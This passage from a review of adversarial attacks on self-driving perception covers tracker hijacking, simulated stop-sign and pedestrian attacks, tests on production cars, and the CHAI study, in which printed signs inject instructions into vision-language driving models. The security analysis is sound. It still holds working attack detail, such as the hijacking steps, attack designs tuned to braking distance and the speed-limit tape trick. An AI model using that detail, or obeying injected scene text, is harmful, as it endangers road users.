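| Chandorkar and colleagues, altered points | None; digital | Various | Recorded scans | Up to 85% drop in precision for cars on nuScenes |

### Whether a second sensor protects the car

According to Guesmi and Shafique, the core assumption behind combining sensors is that at least one will usually remain reliable. For example, an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road has no depth, so lidar detects only the road surface. Similarly, pulsed light that spoils a camera image does not affect an independent radar.

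How much combining sensors helps depends on how the car handles disagreement between them. If it brakes whenever either the camera or the lidar reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to hide a pedestrian but only one to create a false obstacle. If it brakes only when both report one, the reverse is true. Real systems weight their sensors in more complex ways, but they face the same trade-off between resisting attacks that hide obstacles and resisting attacks that create false ones.

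ATLAS includes one detector that combines camera and lidar, LoGoNet. The attacks changed only the lidar data, so the camera images still showed the real scene. LoGoNet still accepted 37% of the densest parked phantoms, compared with 32% to 37% for the four single-scan detectors that used lidar alone. With 90% of the points removed, it missed the target in 68% of cases, compared with 71% to 77% for the same four. The camera slightly reduced the number of missed cars but didn't reduce the number of false ones. These results cover only one fusion model, and a car might add checks after the detector.

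An attacker can also make false lidar data agree with a genuine camera image. A box in a camera image gives an object's direction but only a rough idea of its distance, so the box corresponds to a long, widening region of space called a frustum. The frustum attack by Hallyburton and colleagues, which Gupta and Passerone describe, places false lidar points in the same frustum as a real object. The camera image shows an object in that direction and does not contradict the false distance. Hallyburton and colleagues evaluated five models that combine camera and lidar in three ways, and three lidar-only designs.

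A single object can also mislead two sensors at once. In 2021, Yulong Cao and colleagues used 3D-printed adversarial objects to attack systems that combine camera and lidar. An object's shape affects both its outline and shading in the camera image and the distances the lidar measures. Gupta and Passerone's summary does not report how often the attack succeeded. They also describe a patch by Wei and colleagues that hid pedestrians from both visible-light and infrared detectors.

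A second sensor helps less with signs, traffic lights and lane markings, which the car reads mainly by camera. Domeke and colleagues add that a car may keep relying on a damaged camera image if nothing marks it as faulty. They did not test their attack on a car that combines sensors.

The Tesla Model X that reacted to phantoms had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. Requiring the radar to confirm every obstacle might have prevented the false stops, but the car might then have ignored a real pedestrian who reflected radar weakly.

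## Simulated driving and the step from missed object to collision

A wrong detection harms someone only if it makes the car brake, steer or accelerate at the wrong moment. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues searched for studies that follow an attack on a model through to a failure of the whole vehicle. They kept 21 of the 9,748 results. Researchers often test such attacks in simulators, where a collision harms no one.

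### How late a detection can come

A car travelling at speed v, with a delay of t seconds before it brakes at a rate a, stops within

d = v·t + v²/(2a).

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a delay of 0.5 seconds before it brakes at 7 m/s², needs 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 metres to stop. If it first detects a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, it covers 6.9 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 8.1 metres for braking. It hits the pedestrian at √(13.9² − 2 × 7 × 8.1) = 8.9 m/s, or 32 km/h.

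| Distance at first detection | Impact speed from 50 km/h | Impact speed from 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | Car stops | Car stops |
| 20 m | 11 km/h | Car stops |
| 15 m | 32 km/h | Car stops |
| 10 m | 44 km/h | Car stops |
| 5 m | 50 km/h | 27 km/h |

The dangerous attacks are those that keep the pedestrian hidden until the car is too close to stop. At 50 km/h, an attack that works only beyond 25 metres still leaves the car room to stop, and one that starts to work at 5 metres is too late because the car would already have detected the pedestrian and begun braking.

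A false obstacle can cause harm much faster. If the car brakes at the same rate for half a second, it slows by 13 km/h, and a driver following closely may not react in time.

### How tracking bridges missed frames

The planner usually works from tracks rather than single detections. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the common design, in which a Kalman filter estimates each object's position and velocity and predicts where its box will appear in the next frame. The tracker matches each new detection to the predicted box it overlaps most, and the filter then corrects its estimate. If the detector misses the object, the track continues along the predicted path.

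The tracker starts a track only after the detector has found an object in H frames in a row, and deletes the track only after R frames without a match. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation of 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, which is 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. A car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in 2 seconds, more than its stopping distance.

With these settings, an attack that only hides the object must work for 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues base their 98% estimate on this, since a single detection in those 60 frames preserves the track. The best road result they cite from earlier attacks was 72%, with a car at 30 km/h. However, as with the tracker that needs 30 misses in a row, an attack with a much lower average success rate could succeed if the detector's misses were consecutive.

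Under the same rules, it is much easier for an attacker to delay a pedestrian's first appearance in the tracker's output than to remove him later. If the attack hides the pedestrian in a random half of all frames, the detector needs 126 frames on average to find him six times in a row. That takes 4.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 58 metres.

### Hijacking a track

Jia and colleagues also found a way to attack an existing track without hiding the object for long. In tracker hijacking, a patch on a vehicle misleads the tracker in four steps:

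1. The patch hides the vehicle's real box and creates a false box of similar shape, shifted to one side.
2. The false box still overlaps the predicted one enough for the tracker to match them, so the filter gives the vehicle a false sideways velocity.
3. When the detector finds the real vehicle again, the predicted box has moved too far away to match it.
4. The old track continues as a ghost for up to R frames, while the real vehicle has no track until the detector has found it in H frames in a row.

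The attacker chooses the largest shift that the tracker still accepts. For example, if the vehicle's box is 100 pixels wide and the tracker requires an IoU of at least 0.3, a false box shifted by 50 pixels matches the predicted box, because their IoU is 50/150 = 0.33. If the false velocity then moves the predicted box 60 pixels away from the vehicle's real box, their IoU falls to 40/160 = 0.25, and the tracker no longer matches them.

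A patch on a parked car could make it seem to cut in front of the victim's car for up to 2 seconds, long enough to cause an emergency stop. A patch on the car ahead could make that car seem to leave the lane. Jia and colleagues also warn of a crash in this case, but the victim's system would have no track of the real car for only 0.2 seconds, or 2.8 metres of travel at 50 km/h. A crash would be likely only if the cars were very close or the patch kept hiding the car ahead.

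The attack was tested on 20 clips, hand-picked from 100 random ones in a public driving dataset. It needed two or three frames on average. With three frames it succeeded almost every time, while an attack that only hid the vehicle succeeded at most 25% of the time. A single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the filter gave new detections.

An attack succeeded here if the real vehicle no longer matched any existing track. The test did not include the car's reaction. Jia and colleagues altered the patch area digitally and computed a new pattern for each attacked frame. They left physical patches to future work. A printed patch can't change between frames, so it would have to produce the right false box from the right place at the right time. A later attack on pedestrian trackers was also tested on benchmarks, where *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against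 Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) reports that it outperformed attacks on the detector.

### Stop signs that fooled the detector but not the car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, asked whether published stop-sign attacks would make a car run the sign. They tested three attacks (SIB, FTE from 2022, and one from Eykholt's group) on four detectors, in five attack-detector pairings. None of the attacks had public code, so they rebuilt two and printed the SIB signs from images its inventors supplied.

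The researchers combined real footage with a simulated drive:

1. They printed full-size signs, set them up beside a real road and filmed them from the driving lane, from 45 metres away to 4 metres.
2. They divided this stretch into nine sections and measured how often each detector found the sign in each section, using at least 400 frames per section.
3. They drove a simulated car towards a stop sign in SVL, a driving simulator. In each section, the program randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output as often as the real detector had missed it.
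4. A tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and controllers from or similar to those in production systems turned the remaining detections into driving.

They ran each combination ten times at 40, 48 and 56 km/h, typical speeds on American roads with stop signs. At speeds where the car stopped correctly for an unaltered sign, no attack made it cross the stop line, even though the attacks' success rates on single frames reached 71.2%.

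That highest figure, from the attack by Eykholt's group on YOLOv2, is misleading because YOLOv2 could not detect even the unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away. Across the nine sections, YOLOv2 missed the unaltered sign in an average of 66.4% of frames, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

The attacks also worked at the wrong distances. The table shows how often YOLOv5 missed the sign, including results for a redesigned version of FTE:

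| Distance | Unaltered sign | Original FTE | Redesigned FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| 20–25 m | 1% | 12% | 93% |
| 25–30 m | 11% | 52% | 100% |
| 30–35 m | 48% | 96% | 100% |
| 35–40 m | 75% | 100% | 100% |

At 56 km/h, the simulated car needed about 20 metres to brake. The original attack was effective at hiding the sign at distances beyond 30 metres, but the detector then had another 10 metres to find the sign and start tracking it before the car had to brake.

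### Designing the attack around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues' redesign, SysAdv, changes the images used to compute the pattern. Earlier attacks averaged over many sizes of sign, with each size equally likely. A camera on a moving car doesn't see all sizes equally often. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = f·L/D pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the car starts at distance D₀ and drives at constant speed v while the camera records η frames a second, the number of frames before the sign reaches size s is

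F = (D₀ − f·L/s) · η/v.

The derivative of F with respect to s is η·f·L/(v·s²), so the share of frames showing a given size is inversely proportional to the square of that size. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 76 centimetres wide grows from 19 to 25 pixels as the car approaches from 40 metres to 30, and from 38 to 76 pixels between 20 metres and 10. Both stretches take the same time, but drawing sizes uniformly would give the second six times as many training images as the first.

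SysAdv therefore samples each sign size s with probability proportional to 1/s². It also limits the range of distances to leave out sizes that can't affect the outcome. The upper limit is roughly the distance at which the detector starts to find an unaltered sign, and the lower limit is the braking distance.

The table shows how often the car ran the stop sign under the original and redesigned attacks. A dash marks speeds that Wang and colleagues excluded because the car did not reliably stop even for an unaltered sign.

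| Attack and detector | 40 km/h | 48 km/h | 56 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's group, YOLOv2 | 0% → 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 0% → 40% | 0% → 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 0% → 10% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 100% |

The two changes together added about 70 percentage points on average, compared with about 20 for the new size distribution alone and about 28 for the narrower range alone. For YOLOv5 at 40 km/h, the combined version failed at first and reached 10% only after Wang and colleagues added a smoothing term.

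This attack is more effective at higher speeds because a faster car has to decide whether to stop from farther away, where the sign looks smaller and the pattern works better. At 40 km/h the car can still stop from about 10 metres away, and the redesigned FTE pattern hardly works between 10 and 15 metres.

### How firm the zero is

Whether the earlier attacks fail depends partly on how hard the simulated car can brake. In a further test at 56 km/h, Wang and colleagues ran FTE against YOLOv5 with three tracker settings and two braking rates. With braking at 6 m/s², the original attack again never succeeded. With gentler braking at 3.4 m/s², it made the car drive past the sign without stopping in up to half of the runs. At the gentler rate, the car needs 36 metres to stop, and at that distance the original pattern hides the sign almost completely. Across all six settings, the original attack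 succeeded in 18% of runs and the redesigned one in 98%.

Ten runs is also a small sample. A car that stops correctly in all ten could still have a true failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

Deleting detections at random probably favours the car. Each frame is treated independently, so unless the attack's success rate is close to 100%, this breaks up the long runs of misses that can occur on a real road. Other features of the setup may favour the attacker. For example, the simulated car has no map of stop signs, and some commercial systems seem to remember a sign after detecting it.

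The results were different for pedestrians. Wang and colleagues tested the adversarial T-shirt designed by Xu and colleagues in the same way, except that they pasted the pattern onto recorded video instead of printing it. Averaged over three detectors and three speeds, the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with the redesigned one. With YOLOv5, the original pattern caused collisions in none of the runs at 40 km/h but in 60% of them at 56 km/h.

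So the finding that earlier attacks have no system-level effect applies to stop signs, not to every hiding attack. Wang and colleagues give no collision rate for a pedestrian in an ordinary T-shirt, however, so it's unclear how many of the pedestrian collisions the pattern caused. The car also relied on the camera alone, and they accept that checking pedestrians against lidar may make such effects harder to achieve, though they don't regard it as a complete defence.

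### Driving models that go from image to action

An end-to-end network may have no separate tracker to keep track of an object that it misses in one frame. *AD²* tested two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. Both combine cameras with lidar, and Interfuser also has a safety controller that can restrict the planned movement.

Both drove a 1,130-metre town route in heavy traffic, in a simulation that ran at 20 steps a second. The researchers altered only the camera images, using three attacks: blur like that caused by aiming sound at an image stabiliser, coloured stripes like those caused by electromagnetic interference, and a digital perturbation meant to create ghost objects. The attacker had no access to the driving system and could not query it, but could use other models to compute the perturbation.

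The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for every infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles therefore scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. These are some of the scores:

| Attack | Frames altered | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
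| None | None | 100.0 | 74.2 |
| Blur | All | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | Every 4th | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, weaker version | All | 23.4 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, weaker version | Every 4th | 1.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, weaker version | Every 11th | 60.0 | 42.0 |
| Stripes, strongest version | All | 0.3 | 60.0 |
| Stripes, strongest version | Every 4th | 100.0 | 12.6 |
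| Stripes, strongest version | Every 11th | 21.6 | 100.0 |

Continuous blur had the clearest effect. Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck. Interfuser completed only 9% of the route and was on average 5 metres from the centre of its lane. Both failed even though the lidar was undisturbed. These runs account for the reported drop in driving score of up to 99%.

But a score near zero doesn't always mean a crash. With the strongest stripes in every frame, Transfuser scored 0.3 without any collisions, because it drove about 3 metres and then stayed still. A stationary car may block traffic, but it is less dangerous than one that hits 11 things.

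The results for ghost objects and stripes are erratic. Adding ghost objects to every fourth frame hurt Transfuser far more than adding them to every frame. Interfuser, which had driven so cautiously without an attack that it ran out of time, scored a perfect 100 in three of its nine runs with stripes. The researchers suggest that the effect depends on whether the disturbance covers something important at a critical moment. That is plausible, but the variation could also be due to chance. They note that tiny differences can change the rest of a drive, yet they report only one score per setting and don't say whether they repeated any runs. One collision with a vehicle takes 40 points off the score, so many of the differences in the table could each come from a single unlucky encounter.

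They conclude that altering about two frames a second can destabilise the driving. Every Transfuser test at that rate included at least one collision. The evidence for Interfuser is weaker, with scores ranging from 42 to 100. The tests had no control with harmless random noise at the same rate.

### Printed instructions to a language model

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. In DriveLM, for example, the model answers a series of questions about what surrounds the car and then about what the car should do. A sign in the scene can act as an instruction to the model, much as text hidden on a web page can misdirect a chatbot.

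Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, searched for one sign that would produce the attacker's chosen answer in as many images of a scene as possible. A second language model proposed short phrases and received feedback on which had worked. A search program then tried combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour, concentrating on those close to the best ones. The attacker can submit images to the target model and knows its instructions, but does not need its weights.

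The wording and colour of a sign both affected whether the attack worked. A sign reading "Proceed" failed to move a car that had stopped for pedestrians, but the same word in slightly different colours succeeded. In tests where the attacker wanted the car to proceed, signs with well-chosen phrases but plain colours worked on GPT-4o in 66% of cases. Optimising the colours as well raised this to 84%.

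For the main driving test, Burbano and colleagues put DriveLM's questions to two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, with signs pasted digitally into photographs from nuScenes. The attack succeeded in 81.8% of cases with GPT-4o and 54.7% with InternVL. On photographs that the search had not used, the rates were similar:

| Model | Attacker's answer without a sign | Attacker's answer with a sign |
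|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL gave the answer the attacker wanted in a third of cases with no sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's higher rate may come from its better reading of text. If so, a newer model that reads signs better would not necessarily be safer. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in their examples.

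They then printed signs and placed them on or beside a small robot car that blocked the path of another. GPT-4o's output was for the second car to proceed in 88% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 93% with the sign beside it, compared with 4% without a sign. One output included the danger of a collision but still selected going ahead, with the sign given as a reason to think it was safe.

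GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 are general models from 2024 without extra training for driving. Burbano and colleagues argue that such training alone would not remove the weakness, but they didn't test this.

### Closed-loop results and single decisions

An open-loop test feeds recorded or separate images to the system and scores each output. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's response to one frame affects what its sensors receive next. Errors can therefore build up, as when a slight turn points the camera at the verge, but the vehicle also gets chances to recover.

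| Test | What moved | Did the response affect the next input? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, tracker hijacking | Nothing; recorded clips | No | Loss of the correct track |
| Wang and colleagues, signs and pedestrians | Simulated car | Partly | Running the sign or hitting the pedestrian |
| *AD²*, camera attacks | Simulated car | Yes | Driving score |
| Burbano and colleagues, driving questions | Nothing; stored photographs | No | One command |
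| Burbano and colleagues, robot car | Nothing during scoring; new photographs | No | One command |
| Burbano and colleagues, drone landing | Simulated drone | Yes | Which roof the drone landed on |

Wang and colleagues' test falls between the two. If the simulated car brakes, it stays longer in its current section of road, so braking affects which detection rate applies next. But the detector never receives an image from the simulated car's position.

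Burbano and colleagues describe the robot test as closed-loop, but they calculated its success rates from the model's answers to photographs. Their drone test, run in the simulator AirSim, was closed-loop. Without an attack, the drone always landed on the safe roof. When the obstructed roof had a sign saying it was safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. This shows that a sign can steer a moving machine through repeated views, but a comparable test for cars is still missing. A car that received the wrong command once might receive the right one a moment later, or an emergency brake might override it.

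The evidence for end-to-end cars is limited for a similar reason. Of three earlier attacks that *AD²* compares with its own, two used only recorded images, and the third used a simulated car on roads without traffic. Modular systems have stronger closed-loop evidence, including a simulation in which Sato and colleagues' dirty road patch caused a car to steer into a barrier or truck.

### Objections to the simulators

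A detector can respond differently to a rendered street than to a real one, and Wang and colleagues' data suggest the gap can be large. On the real road, YOLOv2 detected an unaltered stop sign 15 to 20 metres away in 31% of frames. In a separate test entirely inside the simulator, it detected a sign carrying an adversarial pattern at that distance in 99% of frames. Different camera settings may explain part of this gap, but a simulation that relied on those rendered images could be badly wrong about when a real car would detect the sign.

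This is why they used detection rates from real footage. They also cite earlier studies in which SVL's results agreed closely with physical tests of the same setup. Every result still depends on one phone camera, one road and sunny weather. *AD²* has no such correction. Its blur and stripes are image filters that imitate attacks on hardware, and both driving systems had learned to drive in CARLA, so the systems could respond better or worse to real images under attack.

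Both groups prefer simulation because it costs less than road tests and can cover situations that road tests can't. The second reason is a good argument for simulation in general, but these studies cover few situations. *AD²* tested attacks on a single route, and Wang and colleagues used one city map at noon on a sunny day.

The simulated vehicles also lacked much of what a production car has. Wang and colleagues' car had no second sensor to confirm a pedestrian, and neither study included a human driver who might brake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the system they assembled and that the effect on real vehicles is still unclear. They name commercial systems such as Tesla's as an important next target.

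Leaving out lidar or a driver makes the simulated collision rates too high as estimates for a well-equipped car. It also strengthens the finding that the original stop-sign attacks failed, because even a simple car with hard brakes and a basic tracker stopped in time.

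## Tests on vehicles on sale

Production cars contain many parts that simulators leave out, but carmakers rarely publish how those parts work, so researchers usually have to test a car by driving it past an altered sign and watching the dashboard. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues report what they describe as the first large-scale measurement of this kind. Some of them had worked on the 2023 simulation in which published attacks failed to make a car run a stop sign.

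### Four cars and three attacks

The study tested four car models from leading brands in the United States. Wang and colleagues list five models without revealing which one they didn't test, to protect the manufacturers. They used a stop sign and a 25 mph (40 km/h) speed limit sign.

The researchers concentrated on hiding attacks and chose SIB, FTE and the attack from Eykholt's group. These were the only three physical hiding attacks that earlier work had shown to transfer to a model the attacker had no access to, so they seemed the most likely to work on a commercial system. The researchers computed each attack on two substitute detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

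The researchers drove each car towards the altered sign at 5 mph (8 km/h) on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful unless the car displayed the correct sign. They repeated the test several times for each combination of car, sign, attack and substitute detector.

Checking whether a car's display shows a sign tests more than the detector's output on single frames, but it doesn't test how the car drives. Some cars only show the sign to the driver, so a sign missing from the display doesn't necessarily change how the car moves.

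*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reports that two of the 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern succeeded every time, and that the average success rate over all 30 was 6.67%. Since 2/30 is 6.67%, the other 28 must have failed every time. Success evidently depended on the combination and varied little from one run to the next.

Wang and colleagues found that some commercial systems were much more vulnerable to transferred attacks than the research models were, contrary to the expectation that commercial systems are harder to fool. Success on one car was also a poor guide to success on others. FTE's inventors had reported success on a new vehicle, and University of Maryland's *Physical adversarial examples could deceive an autonomous vehicle's traffic sign recognition system* shows their hiding attack on a speed limit 40 sign, but Wang and colleagues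 did not find that this success generally carried over to the cars they tested.

### Signs that stay in memory

One probable reason for the failures is a design the researchers call spatial memorisation. Once the car recognises a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it no longer needs to react, for example after passing it. In one demonstration, Wang and colleagues showed a car a stop sign for one second, then hid the sign, and the car still had it in memory 60 seconds later.

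An ordinary tracker would have deleted the sign after about two seconds. That limit suits pedestrians and vehicles because they move, but a stop sign stays in place, and a car should still stop for it after a lorry has blocked the camera's view.

This memory makes hiding attacks harder, because they have to work whenever the car could otherwise recognise and store the sign. It makes appearing attacks easier, because they have to work only once, for long enough to get a false sign into memory.

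Suppose a car records 20 frames on each approach, the attack's success in each frame is independent of the others, and the car stores a sign after detecting it once. A hiding attack that works in 90% of frames would keep the sign hidden for the whole approach about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). An appearing attack that works in 10% of frames would succeed at least once in about 88% of approaches (1 − 0.9²⁰). To succeed in half of approaches, a hiding attack would have to work in 96.6% of frames and an appearing attack in 3.4%.

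Real frames are not independent. Glare may affect a whole approach in the same way, or the attack may fail at the same distance every time, so the same frame averages can produce very different results:

| Pattern of success over 20 frames | Hiding attack, 90% of frames | Appearing attack, 10% of frames |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame independent | 12% of approaches | 88% of approaches |
| All frames in an approach alike | 90% | 10% |
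| Same two frames differ from the rest every time | 0% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues use a simpler version of the last case, in which an attack always fails in the first half of the approach and always succeeds in the second. The usual score is 50% for both hiding and appearing attacks. With spatial memorisation, the hiding attack never succeeds and the appearing attack always does.

### Scoring a whole approach

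Their own metrics divide the approach into segments of length v·t, where v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time in which the system can store a detected sign. If h₁ to hₘ are the chances that a hiding attack succeeds in each of m segments, and a₁ to aₘ are the same for an appearing attack, the idea for independent segments is

hiding success = h₁ · h₂ · … · hₘ

appearing success = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₘ).

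With five segments and a 50% chance in each, the hiding attack succeeds in 3.1% of approaches and the appearing attack in 96.9%.

Wang and colleagues used these metrics to rescore published attacks. The success rate of hiding attacks computed with full knowledge of the model fell from about 56% to about 7%. The rate for transferred hiding attacks was about 13%. An attacker with more knowledge should succeed more often, so the 7% and 13% figures probably come from different sets of attacks.

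The new scores also change which attacks and improvements look worthwhile. When an earlier work proposed both a hiding and an appearing attack, the hiding attack could look easier under the usual metrics but much harder under the new ones. One design change that had seemed to add more than 20 percentage points added only 1 under the new metrics. The researchers calculated these scores from detection rates and did not drive a car to check each one.

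The formulas also suggest that hiding attacks were less likely to succeed in the slow test drives than they would be at higher speeds, because segment length depends on speed. If a car can recognise a sign from 30 metres away and needs half a second to store it, the approach has about 27 segments at 8 km/h and about four at 56 km/h. A hiding attack that works in 90% of segments would then succeed in 6% of slow approaches and 66% of fast ones. The 6.67% average might therefore be too low for normal traffic, although a system whose detector is never fooled would recognise the sign at either speed.

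### False signs on two production cars

Ningfei Wang, the study's lead author, said that spatial memorisation makes it "much easier than we expected" to fake a stop sign (UC Irvine, 2025). However, the study's road measurements focused on hiding attacks, and its argument about appearing attacks came from theoretical and numerical analysis.

The announcement also covers more than the test measured. It says the attacks can cause unintended emergency braking and speeding, but the test recorded only what the cars displayed. It mentions Waymo's driverless rides to show why the subject matters, but the tested vehicles were all consumer models.

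Direct evidence for appearing attacks came later in 2025, when Ma and colleagues tested false signs they had made with an image generator on two cars from leading brands. One car could not recognise stop signs, so the main test used a false 5 km/h speed limit sign. They tested a false "Children Crossing" sign on another car. Wang and Alfred Chen worked on both this study and the earlier one.

The researchers drove each car past the false sign ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the sign either directly ahead or to the side. A researcher in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs, they drove the car away from the site and made sure its memory was clear, so that a sign stored on one run would not count as a success on the next.

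The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. This would fit one failure in 30 runs, although Ma and colleagues don't give the total. The result agrees with the prediction that appearing attacks are easier, but the comparison with the 6.67% for hiding attacks isn't controlled, because the cars, signs and attack methods differed and the newer attack transferred unusually well between research models.

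Ma and colleagues also argue that spatial memorisation could raise their false stop sign's success at night from 47.8% of frames to 100% of approaches. That is plausible for a car that detects the sign early enough, but they did not test the production cars at night.

In a separate simulation, Ma and colleagues drove a car towards false stop signs ten times per attack. The car stopped every time for their own sign but never for SIB's sign, which it recognised only at short range. An appearing attack can therefore make a car recognise a false sign without changing how it drives.

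### A T-shirt in front of a robotaxi

Researchers can buy or hire a consumer car, but they can usually test a driverless taxi only as a passenger or from the street. The best-known sign test on a driverless taxi is informal. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) summarises videos in which Jason Carr, an online content creator, stopped Waymo vehicles by wearing a stop-sign T-shirt.

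Commenters objected that the car may have stopped because Carr seemed about to step into the road. Carscoops reports that he then stood on the pavement and the car still stopped. At night it stopped only some of the time, possibly because the shirt reflected less light than a real sign. There is no report of a control test with a plain shirt.

The shirt carried an ordinary picture of a stop sign, so the test provides no evidence about computed adversarial patterns. Stopping for it is also not clearly an error, since a driverless car must obey stop signs held up by road workers and school crossing guards. The hard part is judging whether the person showing the sign has authority to direct traffic.

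No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used a computed pattern on a commercial driverless taxi. Burbano and colleagues tested their signs for vision-language models on a robot vehicle, as The Decoder also reports, but not on a car on sale. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* says this kind of attack is not necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet.

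### Two inches of tape

Results on production cars can become outdated quickly, as an older test shows. In 2020 the security company McAfee published an attack on the Mobileye camera in two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Its researchers first computed stickers that made their own webcam-based classifier misread speed limits. They then put similar stickers on a 35 mph sign, which made a Tesla display 85 mph.

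They then removed stickers one at a time to see when the attack would stop working. It still worked with a single strip of black tape about 2 inches (5 centimetres) long, which extended the middle bar of the 3 and made it look more like an 8. This version no longer used a computed pattern.

In these cars the driver could set the cruise control to the detected speed limit. When the driver did so after the camera misread the sign, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph (137 km/h). MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but McAfee says its researchers braked well before the car reached 85 mph.

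McAfee also found that the attack seemed to work only on the first version of the feature, and only when the driver double-tapped a lever to engage it. Steve Povolny, who led the research group, told Fortune (2020) that people were unlikely to use the attack before truly autonomous vehicles arrived.

The tape did not fool a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera, though the researchers describe this test as very limited. Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape* also reports that Tesla's newest cars at the time had no Mobileye camera and did not appear to read signs at all. But many older Teslas with the vulnerable camera remained on the road.

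### What the manufacturers replied

McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about its findings in the autumn of 2019. Both were interested, but neither announced plans to fix the existing hardware. Mobileye said newer versions of its camera dealt with the problem. Tesla did not immediately respond when CBS News asked for comment.

Mobileye told CBS News that the altered sign could also make a human driver read 85 instead of 35. It added that the system was designed to support human drivers and that autonomous vehicles would not rely on sensing alone. The shape of the digit could reasonably mislead a driver, but most would doubt an 85 mph limit on a road where they had been driving at 35. Fortune notes that manufacturers were already adding maps of speed limits, which could give the car a similar check.

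Mobileye gave a similar answer about projected road signs. According to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, it did not count these as "spoofing", a term it reserved for inputs that a person would not recognise as an attack. This definition makes sense when an attentive driver can ignore the false sign, but it is much less useful for a driverless car, where the camera's mistake matters even if a bystander can see the trick.

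According to The Drive, Mobileye's more recent safeguards compare evidence from several sensors and use maps built from many cars' journeys, so a new sign that other drivers ignore would carry less weight. That should help most against a false sign on a busy road. On a quiet road, or soon after roadworks begin, the system would have little evidence of how other drivers respond.

### How far a few cars represent a fleet

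In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang and colleagues estimate that the four car models they tested accounted for at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This is good coverage for a road test, but one year's sales are a small part of the fleet. Cars of the same model can also differ in camera and software version, so a result from one car may not apply to every car of that model.

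Four models are also too few to rule out weaknesses in other models. If a quarter of all models had a particular flaw, a random sample of four would miss it 32% of the time (0.75⁴). The four tested were popular models, not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is greater.

According to McAfee's page, more than 40 million vehicles used Mobileye cameras, so a flaw in one supplier's product could affect many brands at once. However, that number covers several generations of camera, and the tape worked on an old one but not on a new one.

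Because carmakers update their software, a test result applies only to the version the car was running at the time. An update could remove a weakness overnight, or introduce one through a new model that processes signs differently. Updates also reach cars unevenly, and some weaknesses may remain in old hardware for as long as the cars are in use. Repeating the same test after each major update would be the best check, but nobody seems to have published such a series.

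Wang and colleagues reported their findings to the manufacturers but did not publicly name them or the affected models. This reduces the risk that somebody will copy a successful attack, but it also prevents other researchers from checking whether the weakness is still there.

The three hiding attacks were published between 2017 and 2022, and the researchers computed them on public detectors without adapting them to any of the cars. An attacker who owned the same model of car could try many patterns on it, much as Jing and colleagues used their own Tesla to search for lane stickers. The 6.67% figure is therefore an estimate for three older attacks transferred to 2023-era cars, and a determined attacker might do considerably better.

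Spatial memorisation, in which a car remembers a sign after detecting it, may be a more lasting finding than any of the success rates, because Wang and colleagues found it to be common among the commercial systems they examined. It makes faking a sign easier than hiding a real one, and this asymmetry would remain even with a better detector, as long as cars remember signs. A carmaker could reduce it by requiring several consistent detections, or agreement with a map, before storing a sign, but the car would then react later to real signs.

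## Recorded incidents and the rules for rating the risk

Researchers have attacked production cars in tests, but there seems to be no public record of a collision that an investigator, court or manufacturer attributed to a deliberate attack on a car's perception. This finding is based on research papers, press reports and individual entries in two incident databases. It does not cover court files or the crash narratives that manufacturers send to NHTSA, either of which could contain a case that the literature has missed.

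### Why an attack could go unrecorded

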